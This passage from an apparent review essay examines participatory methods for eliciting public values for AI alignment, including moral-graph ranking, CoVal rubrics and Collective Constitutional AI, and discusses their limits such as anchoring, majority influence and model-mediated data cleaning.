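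To compare two values, GPT-4 wrote a story about someone who moved from one to the other, and participants voted on whether that person had become wiser. If a majority said yes, the researchers linked the two values for that type of situation. They then ranked the values with PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages. If people consider value A wiser than value B, and value D wiser than A, both results count in favour of D.

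About 89% of participants felt that the process represented them well, and 89% thought their value ended up in a fair position. "Informed autonomy", the most common value among people who had considered an abortion themselves, rose in the ranking as more votes came in. It would have fallen slightly if the researchers had counted only direct votes. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the method can identify relevant experience without anyone deciding in advance who the experts are, though it is a single example.

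The main weakness is that participants may have been agreeing with a well-written story, since GPT-4 was instructed to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom. The researchers acknowledge that the model's biases could affect the results. They could test this by showing some participants a story in which the person's values change in the opposite direction.

The interviews could also remove the part of a value that people disagree about. Klingefjord and colleagues list a rule about following the word of a religious leader beside a value from one of the interviews, helping the girl find people with more wisdom and life experience. An atheist could easily support that value, but it leaves out what matters most to someone who believes that God forbids abortion. The high approval ratings suggest that most participants recognised themselves in their cards, and people who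 began with more ideological answers felt just as well represented. But people who agree on a card about wise advice can still disagree about religious authority.

### Time to reflect

People may also leave out a value because they haven't thought of it yet. In *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether people's criteria change when they can explore the choices behind an answer. Five computer science graduate students each picked a request from CoVal, ranked the four responses to it, described the ideal answer and listed the factors an assistant must get right.

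They then spent about 35 minutes exploring a tree of decisions that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had generated for the request. The first decision was about what the user was trying to achieve, and later ones were about the problems that helping might cause and how to respond. Each tree contained 394 possible answers on average. Participants marked the paths through the tree as ideal, acceptable or unacceptable, then revised their descriptions.

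Four of the five students added to their factors. One had chosen a request for a blog title claiming that cow urine cures cancer. This student's original description already included acknowledging the user's religious beliefs so that the user would listen to a warning. After exploring the tree, the student added deferring to a medical professional, asking about the user's intentions and background, and making fewer assumptions. The fifth student kept the same factors but changed the ideal answer to a question about skin-whitening products. The assistant would now explain the history and market and ask what the user wanted to know, instead of leading with the harm the products do.

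This suggests that the first criteria a person writes can be incomplete. But the study had no comparison group, so we don't know whether the tree helped or whether another 35 minutes of thought would have been enough. The tree also introduced its own framing, since Ye and colleagues had designed it with one alignment researcher around the tension between giving users what they ask for and preventing harm. Three participants became more confident in their views and two less confident. One of those two said that greater clarity had caused the doubt.

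### How much the public really decides

Hitzig and colleagues describe CoVal's rubrics as "crowd-originated". *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) sets a stricter standard, calling an approach bottom-up when the relevant people, such as everyone affected by an AI system, determine the content of its rules. None of the projects fully meets this standard.

The organisers chose the topics. OpenAI based CoVal's prompts on 12 principles in its own Model Spec, including fairness, empathy and objectivity. If the Spec overlooks a concern, the prompts may not cover it. However, OpenAI picked principles on which people could reasonably disagree, and participants could write about anything a prompt brought to mind. For example, the prompt about polygyny is linked to a principle about presenting different opinions, but its full list of criteria includes one on Islamic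 context. Soni and colleagues gave participants the most freedom by letting them choose their own questions, but participants still had to talk to a history tutor.

Ready-made examples can also influence what people write. CoVal's participants read six criteria before writing their own, and Hitzig and colleagues accept that this may have anchored their answers. At least nine of Huang and colleagues' 21 initial statements reappear in the final list of 75 principles, some almost word for word, although the researchers considered it unlikely that the initial statements made much difference. Five of the seven statements they had based on Anthropic's list reappear, which accounts for some of the overlap between the two lists.

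Participants might have proposed these ideas anyway, since they submitted similar statements about racism, equality and harm. The examples also served a practical purpose, because people in early trials without them were often confused and made suggestions that were out of scope. Soni and colleagues used examples from an unrelated subject instead, but some participants produced labels such as "summary" and "introduction" until the researchers improved the training. A developer could measure the influence of examples by having half the participants write their criteria before seeing any.

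The language models that cleaned the CoVal data removed criteria they classed as excessively subjective, a description that could fit many sincere statements about faith or respect. OpenAI points out that people reviewed the process and that it released the full version alongside the core. Readers can check how 15 criteria became four, but the full version doesn't include the criteria that the first round of cleaning removed.

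The core criteria are not always as compatible as OpenAI intended. In one prompt, a parent wants help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". The core criteria for the response include avoiding personal opinions and affirming that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Many people would support both, but a religious parent might see the second as an opinion that the first rules out. OpenAI credited GPT-5's chat version with meeting both, although the model's suggested wording left a blank for the parent to fill in the family's belief.

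Majorities have more influence than minorities in most of these methods. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects participants' dominant views. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process used by Huang and colleagues as a kind of majority rule, though it also argues that written principles are easier for the public to understand and debate than the choices of crowdworkers. Group-aware consensus is stricter than a simple majority because either of the two groups can block a statement. A minority can therefore keep out principles it strongly opposes if it is large and distinctive enough for Polis to identify as a group, but this doesn't help it get its own values onto the list.

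Finally, participants rarely vote on the finished list. CoVal's contributors never rated the four core criteria as a set. Participants in *Collective Constitutional AI* voted on individual statements, but not on the merged and reworded principles. A vote on the whole list could reveal gaps that people miss when they judge principles one at a time, as in Bell and colleagues' survey.

A developer may still have good reasons not to follow such a vote. Bergman and colleagues note that people's preferences can conflict with human rights or the law, and that experts may then need to overrule them. Soni and colleagues came closest to a final vote by having each participant rate their agreement with the group's definitions. The Indian participants were still divided over whether the discussion had helped them reach a consensus. Some blamed the lack of time and others their own unwillingness to change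 their minds.
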